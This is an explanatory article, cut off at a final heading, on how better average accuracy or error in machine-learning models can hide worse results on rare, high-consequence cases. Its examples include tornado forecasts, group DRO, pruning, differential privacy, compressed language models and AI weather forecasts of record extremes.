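# How better average accuracy can hide worse results on rare, high-consequence cases

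## How an average can improve while rare cases get worse

Machine-learning models learn from past examples to predict something unknown, such as tomorrow's temperature, whether a scan shows a tumour, or whether a borrower will repay. Developers judge a model on a test set, a collection of cases with known answers that they kept out of training. They summarise its performance over the whole test set with one number, called an aggregate metric. The most familiar is accuracy, the share of cases the model gets right. For quantities such as temperature, a common choice is mean squared error, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome. A new model normally has to beat a baseline on the chosen metric before anyone adopts it. The baseline may be an older model, a system built on the equations of physics, or people doing the same task.

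A rare high-consequence case ("rare case" for short) is one that seldom occurs but where an error does much more harm than usual, such as a record heatwave or an aggressive cancer that looks like a harmless one. A new model can beat its baseline on the aggregate metric and still do worse on rare cases, mostly because there are too few of them to affect the average much. Weather forecasters encountered a version of this problem in the 1880s.

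In 1884 J. P. Finley published the results of experimental tornado forecasts in the United States. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) reports that he put the share of correct forecasts above 95%. A glossary from the NOAA Space Weather Prediction Center divides the outcomes of yes-or-no forecasts into hits (events that were predicted), misses (events that were not predicted), false alarms (predicted events that did not happen) and correct rejections (correct forecasts that nothing would happen). *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a page from the Australian weather research group CAWCR, lists 28 hits, 23 misses, 72 false alarms and 2,680 correct rejections, which gives an accuracy of 96.6%. A forecaster who said "no tornado" every time would have scored 98.2% but missed all 51 tornadoes.

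Two other measures separate Finley from the forecaster who always says no. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of real events that a forecaster catches. Finley caught 28 of 51, or 55%, while the other forecaster caught none. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, which for Finley was 28 of 100. The same problem occurs in medical imaging, where *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023) warns that accuracy can stay high even when a classifier does very poorly on a rare class.

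### The average as a weighted sum

A subgroup is a part of the test set that shares some feature and that testers score separately. Once every case belongs to one subgroup, the overall error rate is a sum: take each subgroup's share of the cases, multiply it by the error rate in that subgroup, and add up the results. With only two subgroups, common and rare, this gives

overall error = (common share × common error) + (rare share × rare error).

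Now replace the old model with a new one that makes fewer errors on common cases and more on rare ones. The overall error still falls whenever

rare share × rise in rare error < common share × fall in common error.

As long as this inequality holds, the aggregate metric improves and the loss on rare cases stays out of sight. A worked example, with 10,000 cases of which 100 are rare:

| | Cases | Old model's errors | New model's errors |
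|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 9,900 | 990 (10%) | 792 (8%) |
| Rare | 100 | 20 (20%) | 50 (50%) |
| All | 10,000 | 1,010 | 842 |
| Accuracy | | 89.9% | 91.6% |

The new model is 1.7 points more accurate overall, but its errors on rare cases have risen from 20 to 50. The left side of the inequality is 0.01 × 0.30 = 0.003, far below the right side, which is 0.99 × 0.02 = 0.0198.

The new model would still have higher overall accuracy than the old one even if it got all 100 rare cases wrong. It would then make 892 errors in total, for an accuracy of 91.1%, which is well above the old model's. When rare cases make up 1% of the total, an improvement of a little over 0.8 percentage points on the common cases is enough to offset getting every rare case wrong.

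Common cases can dominate the averages that people report. According to *TailWeather* (2026), ordinary weather dominates the average error over grid points in weather forecasting, so strong average skill does not guarantee skill in rare conditions. In *Recommendations on test datasets for evaluating AI solutions in pathology*, Homeyer, Geißler and colleagues (2022) write that larger subsets can dominate a measure computed on the entire test set, while differences in performance between subsets can exceed 20%. In *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) complain that industry leaderboards rarely break results down by group.

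The overall figure can stay the same even when results for particular groups change. *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, a 2026 paper, studies language models that have been shrunk to run more cheaply. One compressed model showed about 6 points more stereotypical preference for the male group and about 4 points less for the female group, with an overall change near zero. These figures measure bias rather than error, but changes in error can cancel out in the same way.

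In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) measured a case in which average accuracy rose while accuracy on the rare group fell. They trained image classifiers to tell blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities, and scored four groups separately by hair colour and gender. Blond men were the smallest group, with 1,387 of 162,770 training images. Under standard training, average accuracy was 94.8%, and worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever group the model handles worst, was 41.1%. When they trained again with a penalty on large network weights a thousand times the default, average accuracy rose to 95.8% and worst-group accuracy fell to 37.8%.

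Hair colour is hardly high-stakes, and a drop of 3.3 points in so small a group may come down to a handful of photographs. The more striking comparison is with a third model, which Sagawa and colleagues trained, under the same heavy penalty, to do as well as possible on its worst group. It reached 86.7% there and 93.5% on average. Anyone choosing by average accuracy would have put it last of the three. (Training for low average error tends to produce this kind of trade-off, because common cases supply most of the signal that the model learns from.)

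### What a rare error has to cost

So far every error has counted the same. Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, points out that this is an assumption built into the error rate. How serious one kind of error is relative to another depends on the problem, not on the choice of classifier, and the two kinds need not be equally serious.

In the worked example, the new model avoids 198 errors on common cases and adds 30 on rare ones. The two models do equal harm overall if a rare error is 198 / 30 = 6.6 times as harmful as a common one. If the ratio is higher, the new model is worse overall despite making fewer errors. In general, the break-even ratio is the right-hand side of the inequality divided by the left-hand side. Always forecasting "no tornado" would have removed 72 false alarms from Finley's forecasts and added 28 misses, which would have been an improvement only if a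 missed tornado was less than about 2.6 times as harmful as a false alarm.

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, as its running example. Clinicians often recommend advanced surgery when the estimate reaches 10%. That threshold means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one on a malignant tumour, so it treats the benefit of operating on a malignancy as nine times the harm of operating needlessly. Nine is above the 6.6 in the worked example, so at that ratio the old model is better. Its weighted errors total 990 + 180 = 1,170, and the new model's total 792 + 450 = 1,242.

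*Metrics reloaded* (2022), a set of recommendations for image analysis, gives a milder example that counts a miss as five times as bad as a false alarm. At that ratio, the new model has the lower total, 1,042 against 1,090. Both ratios compare misses with false alarms rather than rare errors with common ones, so they are only a rough guide to how heavily to weight rare errors. Still, they fall on either side of the break-even point, which means reasonable people could look at the same table and disagree about which model to use.

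### Why AUC can hide the same loss

Many models output a score instead of a yes or no, and the user picks an operating threshold above which the score counts as a yes. Developers often compare such models by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots sensitivity against the rate of false alarms among negative cases (those where the event didn't happen) at every possible threshold. If every positive case (where the event happened) is paired with every negative case, AUC is the share of pairs in which the positive case has the higher score. A perfect model gets 1, and random scores get 0.5.

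AUC does fix the problem with Finley's tornadoes. A model that gives every case the same score orders no pair correctly, and by the usual convention for ties its AUC is 0.5, however rare the event. But AUC can still hide worse results when the positive class contains both a common kind and a rare kind. Suppose a test set has 1,000 positives, of which 990 are an easy, frequent type and 10 are a dangerous, unusual one. The frequent type then supplies 99% of the pairs. If the old model orders 90% of pairs correctly for the frequent type and 80% for the unusual type, its AUC is 0.899. If the new model improves to 92% on the frequent type but drops to 50% on the unusual one, which is no better than chance, its AUC is 0.916. These match the accuracy figures in the worked example because the formula is the same, with pairs in place of cases.

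Sudjianto and Liu (2025), in *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics*, derive the general version, in which overall AUC is a weighted sum of the AUCs for each group's positives against each group's negatives, including its own. Each weight is the first group's share of all positives times the second group's share of all negatives. They illustrate this with six cases. The first group has positives scored 0.9 and 0.8 and a negative scored 0.4; the second has a positive scored 0.6 and negatives scored 0.7 and 0.3. Eight of the nine positive-negative pairs are in the right order, so the overall AUC is high, at 0.889. The one wrong pair is among the only two pairs within the second group, so that group's own AUC is 0.5.

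A group that holds 1% of the positives and 1% of the negatives has a 1% weight in an ordinary average such as accuracy. But the positive-negative pairs that lie wholly inside that group make up only 1% of 1%, or one ten-thousandth, of the pairs used to calculate AUC. A model could therefore lose all ability to tell good risks from bad within a small group of borrowers, and the overall AUC would barely change as long as the group as a whole still ranked sensibly against everybody else.

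AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so a high AUC doesn't guarantee good decisions at the operating threshold. Van Calster and colleagues note that dividing all of ADNEX's probabilities by 100 would leave its AUC unchanged, but doctors following the output would then advise even women at extremely high risk against advanced surgery. Hand describes a less artificial case, in which two models' ROC curves cross and the model with the larger AUC is worse over almost the whole range of thresholds that anyone will use. Such crossings are common. Hand cites a comparison on ten datasets, only one of which had a single classifier that was best at every threshold.

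Statisticians disagree about how serious a flaw this is. Hand argues that AUC is incoherent because using it to compare models' classification performance amounts to applying a different cost ratio to each model. Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri replied with *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*. Van Calster and colleagues see no grounds for calling AUC misleading, even for rare events. They say it measures how well a model separates events from non-events, was never meant to reflect costs, and should be reported with a measure that does. The dispute matters less for rare cases than it might seem to, because even on the most charitable reading, AUC averages over pairs of positives and negatives, and a rare type of positive contributes few pairs.

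### A gap, a regression and a missing gain

Studies of rare cases report three different findings, and people often cite one as if it were another.

A performance gap means that one model does worse on rare cases than on common ones. Azhir, Murphy and Estiri (2025), in *The Average Patient Fallacy*, propose measuring it in medicine by subtracting performance on rare cases from performance on common ones. To establish a gap, testers need a single model, separate scores for the two kinds of case, and a metric that means the same thing for both. The last requirement is not always met. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026), a model's accuracy ranged from 0.61 to 0.92 across subgroups found by an automatic search. The share of patients with the condition also varied across those subgroups, from 0.08 to 0.61, which may explain part of the difference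 in accuracy.

A gap in error rates between rare and common cases does not show that a new model made anything worse. Rare cases may be harder for every model and for human experts, and the previous model may have had a wider gap. In the worked example, the old model already got 20% of rare cases wrong, compared with 10% of common ones.

A new model has a tail regression when it does worse than its baseline on rare cases but matches or beats it on the aggregate metric. The new model in the worked example has one. To establish a tail regression, testers need to compare both models on the same rare cases, with the same scoring rule and the thresholds people would use in practice, and find a loss too large to attribute to chance.

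Worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the groups, needs extra care in such a comparison because the lowest-scoring group may differ between models. In *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025), one method for making a classifier fairer lowered worst-group accuracy by 13.3 points. But the "before" and "after" figures frequently came from different groups, so the drop alone did not show how accuracy had changed for any one group.

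If rare cases get worse while the average improves, common cases must have improved, so the gap between their error rates must have widened. But the gap can also widen when both improve, so a wider gap alone doesn't show that rare cases got worse. If the new model had cut errors on common cases from 10% to 5% and on rare cases from 20% to 18%, the gap would have grown from 10 points to 13.

Losses on individual cases are also not enough to show that rare, high-consequence cases got worse. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, put 900 public test questions to successive OpenAI models, 50 times each. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the score on olympiad mathematics rose by 7.3 points, yet GPT-5.5 did reliably worse on 6% of the questions. This is good evidence that an average can hide losses, but nothing marks those questions as rare or high-consequence.

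The remaining finding is that the new model improves on average but does no better on rare cases. In the worked example, this would be a model with an error rate of 8% on common cases and still 20% on rare ones, for an overall accuracy of 91.9%. Nobody is worse off, but only the common cases benefit, and people may take the higher accuracy to mean that rare cases are now safer.

This is hard to prove, since a test with few rare cases will often find no significant difference even if there is one. Testers have to show that any change is too small to matter. Xu and Wu handle the equivalent problem for single questions by calling a question "practically equivalent" only when the whole 95% confidence interval for the change lies within 20 percentage points of zero. If the interval extends beyond that range and they can't show a reliable change either, they call the question inconclusive. On the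 instruction-following test, about a quarter of the questions were inconclusive for the move from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, and a less careful analysis might have counted them as unchanged.

### When the trade-off is defensible

Worse results on rare cases do not always justify keeping the old model. The new model in the worked example makes 168 fewer errors, and if all errors are about equally serious, keeping the old model means accepting those 168 errors to avoid 30. Azhir and colleagues, who criticise reliance on averages, grant that favouring the majority is sometimes right, as in emergency triage and in vaccination programmes, which put common pathogens first. They also warn of a "reverse" fallacy, in which developers focus so much on rare cases that results on common ones get worse.

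The same reasoning can favour a less accurate model. CAWCR notes that when missing a rare event is very expensive, as with fog at an airport, forecasters may be justified in predicting it too often and accepting the false alarms.

The choice of model therefore depends on how much worse a rare error is than a common one, and someone has to set that ratio. Azhir and colleagues suggest minimising the loss on common cases plus λ times the loss on rare cases, while keeping common performance at or above a baseline. They want clinicians, patients, health economists and ethicists to choose λ together and record their reasons. Making the decision openly seems right, but the meaning of λ depends on how the losses are measured. If each loss is an average within its own group, and rare cases are 1% of the total, then the ordinary overall average corresponds to a λ of about 0.01, and the new model in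 the worked example becomes the worse choice once λ passes 0.067. Azhir and colleagues give 2 and 10 as illustrative values. On this reading, a λ of 10 makes one rare error as bad as 990 common ones, and few hospitals would accept that ratio if they saw it stated this way.

Where nobody can estimate how harmful each kind of error is, *Metrics reloaded* recommends reporting each class separately, which at least leaves the choice to the people affected. Overall figures alone can't justify the trade-off, because a model with 91.6% accuracy could make either 50 or 10 errors on the 100 rare cases.

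## Why training for low average error neglects rare cases

When a new model does worse than an older one on rare cases, much of the reason is how developers train models. A model contains adjustable numbers called parameters, often millions or billions of them. A formula called the loss measures how far the model's output for each training example is from the known answer, and a program called the optimiser adjusts the parameters, step by step, to reduce the average loss. Rare cases make up only a small part of that average, just as they do of the average over a test set.

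### Squared error favours cautious forecasts

One problem arises even with unlimited data. Suppose a model forecasts a quantity Y, such as tomorrow's temperature, from inputs X. The inputs never settle the matter completely, so for any given X a range of outcomes remains possible. If the model forecasts f, its expected squared error is

E[(Y − f)² | X] = Var(Y | X) + (E[Y | X] − f)².

The first term is the variance of the outcomes that are still possible, which no forecast can reduce. The second is zero only when f equals the average of those outcomes, the conditional mean. A model trained on squared error therefore learns to forecast the conditional mean, which is less extreme than many of the outcomes it averages.

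Suppose an outcome Y is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and the inputs explain 64% of its variance. Then Y = S + N, where S is the predictable part, with variance 0.64, and N is independent noise, with variance 0.36. A forecaster that predicts the conditional mean, S, has a mean squared error of 0.36, but its forecasts are less extreme than real outcomes, with a variance of 0.64 instead of 1. A second forecaster draws a random outcome from the correct distribution given the inputs, S + N′, where N′ is a fresh draw of the noise. Its forecasts have the same distribution as real outcomes, but its error, N − N′, has variance 0.72, so its mean squared error is twice as large.

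The ranking changes if we judge the forecasters by how often they predict an extreme. Y exceeds 3 (three standard deviations) in 0.135% of cases, and so do the random draws. S has a standard deviation of only 0.8, so it exceeds 3 in 0.009% of cases, about 15 times less often. When Y exceeds 3, S also exceeds 3 only about 4% of the time, compared with about 13% for a random draw. Replacing a simulator that produces realistic draws with a model trained on squared error could therefore halve the average error but remove most forecasts of extremes. This is a central worry about AI weather models.

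Whether this counts as a tail regression depends on the score. When Y equals 3, the expected squared error is about 1.40 for the conditional mean and 1.76 for the random draw, so the conditional mean is still the better forecast by that score. The conditional mean fails people who take the forecast literally and warn only when it exceeds 3. They could use a lower threshold, because when S is 2, Y will exceed 3 about 5% of the time, which is enough to act on for some hazards. But choosing that threshold requires knowing the spread around the forecast, which a single number doesn't include.

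### Each group counts in proportion to its size

The optimiser uses the gradient, a list of how fast the loss changes as each parameter changes. The gradient of the average loss is the average of the examples' gradients, so a group with 1% of the examples gets 1% of the weight. If a model has one parameter, θ, and the loss is θ² on common cases (99% of examples) and (θ − 1)² on rare cases (1%), then the average loss is 0.99θ² + 0.01(θ − 1)², which is lowest at θ = 0.01. This is close to 0, the best value for the common cases, but it leaves the rare cases with a loss of 0.98.

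This example overstates the problem because it forces one setting on both groups. A large network can often learn to treat them differently. As its errors on common cases shrink, their gradients shrink too, and rare cases make up a larger share of the remaining gradient. Frequency weighting therefore does the most damage when resources such as parameters, training time or examples are scarce.

Badhe and colleagues explain that in language models, the expected update from a fact is proportional to how often the fact appears in the training text, and later updates from common material often overwrite what the model learned from a rare fact. A generic guess can also achieve a lower loss than the specific truth. In their example, a model predicts that a person born in 18th-century France was a peasant. Larger models retain more rare facts, but later stages can undo some of this gain. Fine-tuning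 on human feedback relies on small datasets that consist mostly of common material, and the usual methods of generating text discard improbable words, sometimes including the correct one.

Developers then apply the same weighting when they choose between models. They train several versions with different settings and keep the one with the best average on a validation set, made up of examples held back for this purpose. Early stopping ends training when the average validation error stops improving, and leaderboards rank finished models by an average too. A validation set of 1,000 cases might include ten rare ones (1%). If a new version gets five of the ten wrong where the old one got two wrong, overall accuracy drops by 0.3 points. Sampling error at 90% accuracy is nearly a full point, so someone choosing by the average would have no reason to notice the drop.

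### Shortcuts that work for most cases

A feature can predict the answer well in most of the data but mislead in the rest. To study this, Sagawa and colleagues built the Waterbirds dataset by placing photographs of birds on new backgrounds. Waterbirds mostly appear over water and landbirds over land, so a network that relies on the background will be right most of the time. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. Standard training reached 97.3% accuracy on average, but 60.0% on the combination of bird type and background with the lowest accuracy.

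They found a similar pattern in text. In MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, the task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The crowd workers who wrote the sentences often used words such as "never" and "nobody" in contradictions, so those words became a clue to that label. Average accuracy was 82.5%, but worst-group accuracy was 65.7%. In chest X-rays, a drain inserted to treat a collapsed lung can be a similar clue.

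The networks classified at least 99.9% of the training examples correctly even in the worst group, but what they learned from a few dozen rare examples did not carry over to new ones. Results got worse when Sagawa and colleagues kept the network from fitting its training data so closely. A heavy penalty on large weights lowered average accuracy on Waterbirds by only 1.6 points, but worst-group accuracy fell from 60.0% to 21.3%. Early stopping lowered it to 6.7%, while average accuracy was still 93.8%.

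These are all performance gaps within a single model. They count as tail regressions if the baseline used the shortcut less or, like a birdwatcher who looks at the bird, didn't use it at all.

### Why rare examples have to be memorised

Some rare cases have so little in common with the rest of the data that a model can only get them right by memorising them. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) defines a training procedure as having memorised an example's label if models trained with that example label it correctly much more often than models trained without it.

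Feldman treats each class as a mixture of many subpopulations. Pictures of birds, for example, divide by species, angle and setting. When a few subpopulations are common and very many are rare, a training set of n examples will include many subpopulations with exactly one example each. Some of these are outliers that may never recur, and memorising them doesn't help. Others make up about 1/n of all cases, so more examples of them will turn up later. Nobody can tell the two kinds apart from a single example, so a model has to memorise both to get the recurring ones right.

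His numerical example has 50,000 training examples and 50,000 subpopulations, with the i-th most common subpopulation having a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the training examples are the only one from their subpopulation. Each of these that the model fails to fit raises its expected error by at least about 0.47/n, where n is the number of training examples. With ten equally common classes, the lowest achievable error is about 15%, and a model that fits these examples poorly has an error about 7 percentage points higher.

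Low average error and good results on rare cases can go together. In Feldman's model, minimising average error requires learning the rare subpopulations, because each is tiny but together they make up a large share of the data. However, limits on memorisation, such as compression or privacy protection, can reduce accuracy more for less frequent subgroups than for common ones.

The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) warns that memorising can hurt when many labels are wrong, and that it is unclear how far some of the theoretical results extend to typical datasets. However, *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorising rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of rare features.

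### Changes that barely move the average

Developers often modify a model or its training to make it cheaper, more private or more accurate, and then check the average. A short calculation shows why that check can miss damage. Suppose training has reached a point where no small change to the parameters lowers the average loss. The two groups' gradients, weighted by their shares, must then cancel:

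0.99 × common gradient + 0.01 × rare gradient = 0.

The rare group's gradient is therefore 99 times as large as the common group's, and points the opposite way. A small change that raises the rare group's loss by 0.099 lowers the common group's by about 0.001, and the average hardly moves. The same change in reverse would help the rare group, so this only shows that the average is a poor detector. *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy* (2022) identifies two reasons why some groups lose more than others: larger gradients, and a loss that curves more steeply, so that it climbs faster as the parameters move away from their best values. (If the network already fits every training example, all the gradients are near zero and the curvature matters more.)

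**Pruning** sets many of a network's weights to zero. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained 30 networks at each level of pruning, to separate its effects from chance differences between training runs. The networks classified photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Removing half the weights lowered average accuracy only from 76.7% to 75.9%, but accuracy on 170 classes changed by significantly more or less than the average did. At 70% pruning, average accuracy was 75.0% and 372 classes differed significantly from the average change. About 50 classes would pass the 5% significance threshold by chance, so the 68 that passed at 30% pruning are weak evidence of an effect, but 372 is far more than chance would explain. Some classes gained relative to the average, though the typical loss was much larger than the typical gain.

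Many of the affected images were already poor test cases. People who reviewed a sample found the official label wrong or inadequate for 20% of the affected images, compared with 9% of other images.

*Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, a 2020 follow-up by Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues, used the same celebrity photographs as Sagawa and colleagues. Removing 95% of the weights lowered accuracy from 94.7% to 93.4%. The false-alarm rate, the share of non-blond people classified as blond, rose in relative terms by 49.5% among men and 6.3% among women. The increase among men is not strong evidence that pruning hurts rare groups, because non-blond men are common in the data and their false-alarm rate only rose from 0.93% to about 1.4%. The rare group is blond men. Pruning raised their miss rate, the share classified as non-blond, from 62.7% to about 68%, a smaller increase in percentage points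 than among the more common blond women, whose miss rate rose from 19.1% to about 27%.

**Differential privacy** limits how much any one training example can influence the finished model, which makes it harder to work out whose data went into it. The usual method shortens any example's gradient that exceeds a set length, which is called clipping, and then adds random noise. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, tested this on handwritten digits after cutting the number of training examples of "8" from 5,851 to 500, so that each batch of 256 images held only two or three 8s. Early in ordinary training, the average gradient for 8s had a length of 12, against less than 3 for well-represented digits, so clipping removes far more of what the network could learn from 8s. Without privacy protection, the network got 97% of 8s and 99% of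 2s right. With it, accuracy fell to 77% on 8s but only to 98% on 2s. Clipping without noise gave 93% on 8s.

This is the clearest of the older results because the experimenters made the class rare themselves and could compare the results with those of the same network trained normally. Rarity isn't the only factor, though. In a separate test on photographs of plants and animals, the private model still did well on reptiles, a relatively rare class. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also trained language models to predict the next word. The models' accuracy was a little over 18% with or without privacy, but the private models used a narrower range of words and did worse for people with moderately sized vocabularies.

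**Data augmentation** alters training images at random, for example by cropping them, so that the network learns to cope with variation. In *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun averaged results over 20 training runs and found that stronger cropping raised ImageNet accuracy overall but lowered it for some classes, including "barn spider", where it fell from 68% to 46%. Developers who tune by average accuracy will therefore pick a setting that is bad for those classes.

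Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, traced part of the harm to crops that no longer match their labels. A tight crop of a car may show only a wheel, so the network learns to label wheels as cars. Moving from mild to strong cropping raised average accuracy on ImageNet from 74.7% to 76.8%, while accuracy on the 50 worst-hit classes fell from 59.1% to 53.9%. This looks like a tail regression, but they chose those classes because they had lost the most accuracy. When they accepted any label that human reviewers considered plausible, the loss on those classes shrank from about 5 points to 1, and accuracy on "barn spider" was highest under the strongest cropping. ImageNet's classes are also roughly similar in size, so rarity explains little of the pattern.

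Some of the harm was real, and Kirichenko and colleagues reduced it. Exempting the worst-hit classes from cropping, as Balestriero and colleagues had tried, made things worse. Cropping less in the classes to which the model wrongly assigned other images (for example, in "car" rather than "wheel") raised accuracy on the 50 classes to 56.3% and left the average at 76.7%.

### Compressed language models

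The image classifiers in these experiments are old, and much compression research is now on language models. Results from 2026 are mixed on whether compression harms rare knowledge most.

*Saying, Not Knowing* (Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak, 2026) tested whether 27 quantised models could define 429 rare English words and, separately, use each one in sentences. At the most aggressive setting, with about 2.6 bits per parameter instead of 16, models with fewer than two billion parameters gave 20% to 67% fewer correct definitions than at their highest precision. All eight of these small models lost more on rare words than on common ones, and the difference was statistically significant in six. One of them treated "dirge" as a possible misspelling of "dire" but still used it fluently in sentences, so a reader would have had little warning that it could not define the word. Most models above about three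 billion parameters kept their ability to define the words, and a common 4-bit format did no measurable harm to models with one billion or more.

Perplexity, the usual aggregate measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, was a poor guide to the damage. It rose by 44.7% in one model that lost 3.6% of its definitions and by 47.6% in another that lost 43.6%.

*The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* found the opposite pattern for facts. Across 11 compression methods and three models with eight or nine billion parameters, accuracy generally fell by a larger proportion on questions about famous people and things than on questions about obscure ones. After 5% of its layers were removed, one model missed 19% of the questions about obscure subjects that it had previously answered correctly, compared with 38% to 40% for better-known subjects. The pattern was less consistent on a second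 set of questions, and accuracy remained higher for famous subjects throughout. Singh and colleagues see no conflict with their own results, because they also found little damage in models of this size and because a subject's popularity differs from a word's frequency. The few obscure facts a model gets right may also include many that are easy to guess.

According to the two studies, aggregate metrics understate how much compression changes a model's answers. In *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, even mild compression turned 22% to 35% of previously correct answers into wrong ones. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) cites earlier work in which 5% to 13.6% of answers switched between right and wrong under quantisation while accuracy fell by less than 2%. The measured loss also depends on the test. *ACE-Compression* (2026) reports that broad exam knowledge survives quantisation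 better than many finer-grained abilities, and Singh and colleagues describe a study of Japanese in which the drop was 1.7% on automatic tests but 16% in human evaluation.

There is good evidence that moderate compression causes hidden changes in large models, but not that it generally biases them against rare knowledge. The evidence for such a bias is much stronger in small, heavily compressed models, which are the ones people are likely to run on cheap hardware.

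### Reweighting and worst-group training

The most direct remedy is to change the weights in the average. If group g makes up a share p_g of the training data and has average loss L_g(θ), standard training minimises the sum of p_g × L_g(θ) over all groups. Reweighting multiplies each term by a chosen weight. The most common choice, 1/p_g, makes every group count equally. In the one-parameter example, this choice moves θ from 0.01 to 0.5. The rare group's loss falls from 0.98 to 0.25, but the average loss over all cases rises from about 0.01 to 0.25.

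Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

minimise over θ: max over g of L_g(θ).

The version by Sagawa and colleagues keeps a running weight for each group. At each step it increases the weights of groups with high loss, rescales the weights to sum to one, and then updates the parameters using those weights. They compared it with standard training and reweighting on three datasets, in each case tuning the settings and stopping at the point with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data:

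| | Standard: average / worst group | Reweighted: average / worst group | Group DRO: average / worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0% / 63.7% | 95.1% / 88.0% | 93.5% / 91.4% |
| Celebrity hair colour | 94.9% / 47.8% | 92.9% / 83.3% | 92.9% / 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 82.8% / 66.4% | 81.2% / 64.8% | 81.4% / 77.7% |

Group DRO lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points and raised worst-group accuracy by 11 to 41 points. The loss was much smaller relative to the gain than in the one-parameter example, presumably because a large network can learn to handle both groups. Reweighting did nearly as well on the two image datasets but lowered both average and worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI, apparently because training focused on the rare group and the network fitted the others poorly.

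Group DRO can also fail. With default settings on the celebrity photographs, it did no better on the worst group than standard training. The network had fitted nearly every training image, so every group's training loss was close to zero and the method had nothing left to correct. It worked only when Sagawa and colleagues prevented such a close fit with a heavy weight penalty or early stopping. The same measures made standard training worse for rare groups, so a developer who uses them without group DRO could do harm.

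Models also tend to do worse on small groups in new data than in training. To allow for this, Sagawa and colleagues added a term C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of examples in the group and C is a constant they tuned. On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. When they set C too high, the model did better on the small groups but worse on the large ones.

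Both methods need someone to name the groups and label the training examples in advance, which is impossible for a danger that nobody has thought of. Both are also hard to combine with privacy protection. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov note that the standard guarantees no longer hold if some examples get extra weight. Group DRO also does not account for how much harm an error does. If one group has high loss because its labels are unreliable, the method will keep concentrating on that group, even if mistakes there do little harm and mistakes elsewhere are deadly.

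Neither remedy fixes the problem with squared error. As long as the weights depend only on the inputs, the best forecast for any given input is still the conditional mean, so the model will still predict extremes too seldom. Developers have to train the model to produce a probability distribution, or a set of realistic possible outcomes, instead of a single guess to correct this.

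## Weather forecasts of record-breaking heat, cold and wind

Weather forecasting provides the most evidence on tail regressions, because forecasters can check their predictions worldwide several times a day. The usual baseline is a physics-based model, which divides the atmosphere into grid cells and solves the equations of motion, heat and moisture step by step. A leading example is HRES, the high-resolution forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). AI weather models learn from decades of past weather how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next, and can produce a forecast in minutes. Most learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines old observations with a physics-based model.

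### HRES against three AI models on records

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, compared HRES with the AI models GraphCast (Google DeepMind), Pangu-Weather (Huawei) and FuXi (a team in Shanghai). For each grid cell and calendar month, they found the highest temperature, lowest temperature and strongest wind in ERA5 between 1979 and 2017, nearly the same data the AI models were trained on. Any later value beyond one of these extremes counted as a record. A heat record can therefore be a mild March day, if no March day in that grid cell was as warm during those years.

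The paper reports 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records over land in 2020, excluding Antarctica. With 244,450 grid cells and two readings a day, about one reading in 1,100 was a heat record.

Error here means root mean squared error. Over all cases in 2020, GraphCast and FuXi had lower temperature errors than HRES at most lead times (how far ahead a forecast looks), but Pangu-Weather did not. For wind, all three AI models beat HRES at nearly every lead time. On record-breaking cases alone, HRES had the lowest error for heat, cold and wind at almost all lead times. Its advantage was largest in the first few days and smaller beyond five days. On these figures, GraphCast and FuXi show a tail regression for temperature, and all three AI models show one for wind.

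Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in 2018, in different seasons and across climate zones. It also held when they kept only the largest exceedance per month in each cell. That check is useful because one heatwave can break records in hundreds of neighbouring cells for days, so there were far fewer independent events than broken records.

The AI forecasts were generally too cool on heat records and too warm on cold ones, and they predicted too few records of every kind. The amount by which they underestimated how extreme an event was grew almost linearly with the margin by which it broke the old record. HRES had a much smaller bias, and its error on cold records hardly changed with the margin. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the AI models behave as if they had a soft cap near the most extreme value in their training data, whereas the equations in a physics-based model have no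 such limit. They expected AI models that forecast a range of outcomes to have a similar problem, because those models learn from the same historical data.

Tandon (2026), in *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*, quotes Fischer calling the result a "warning shot" against replacing physics-based models too quickly. Leonardo Olivetti, a researcher who was not involved in the project, told her that the three AI models are from an older generation.

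### Scoring only the records that happened

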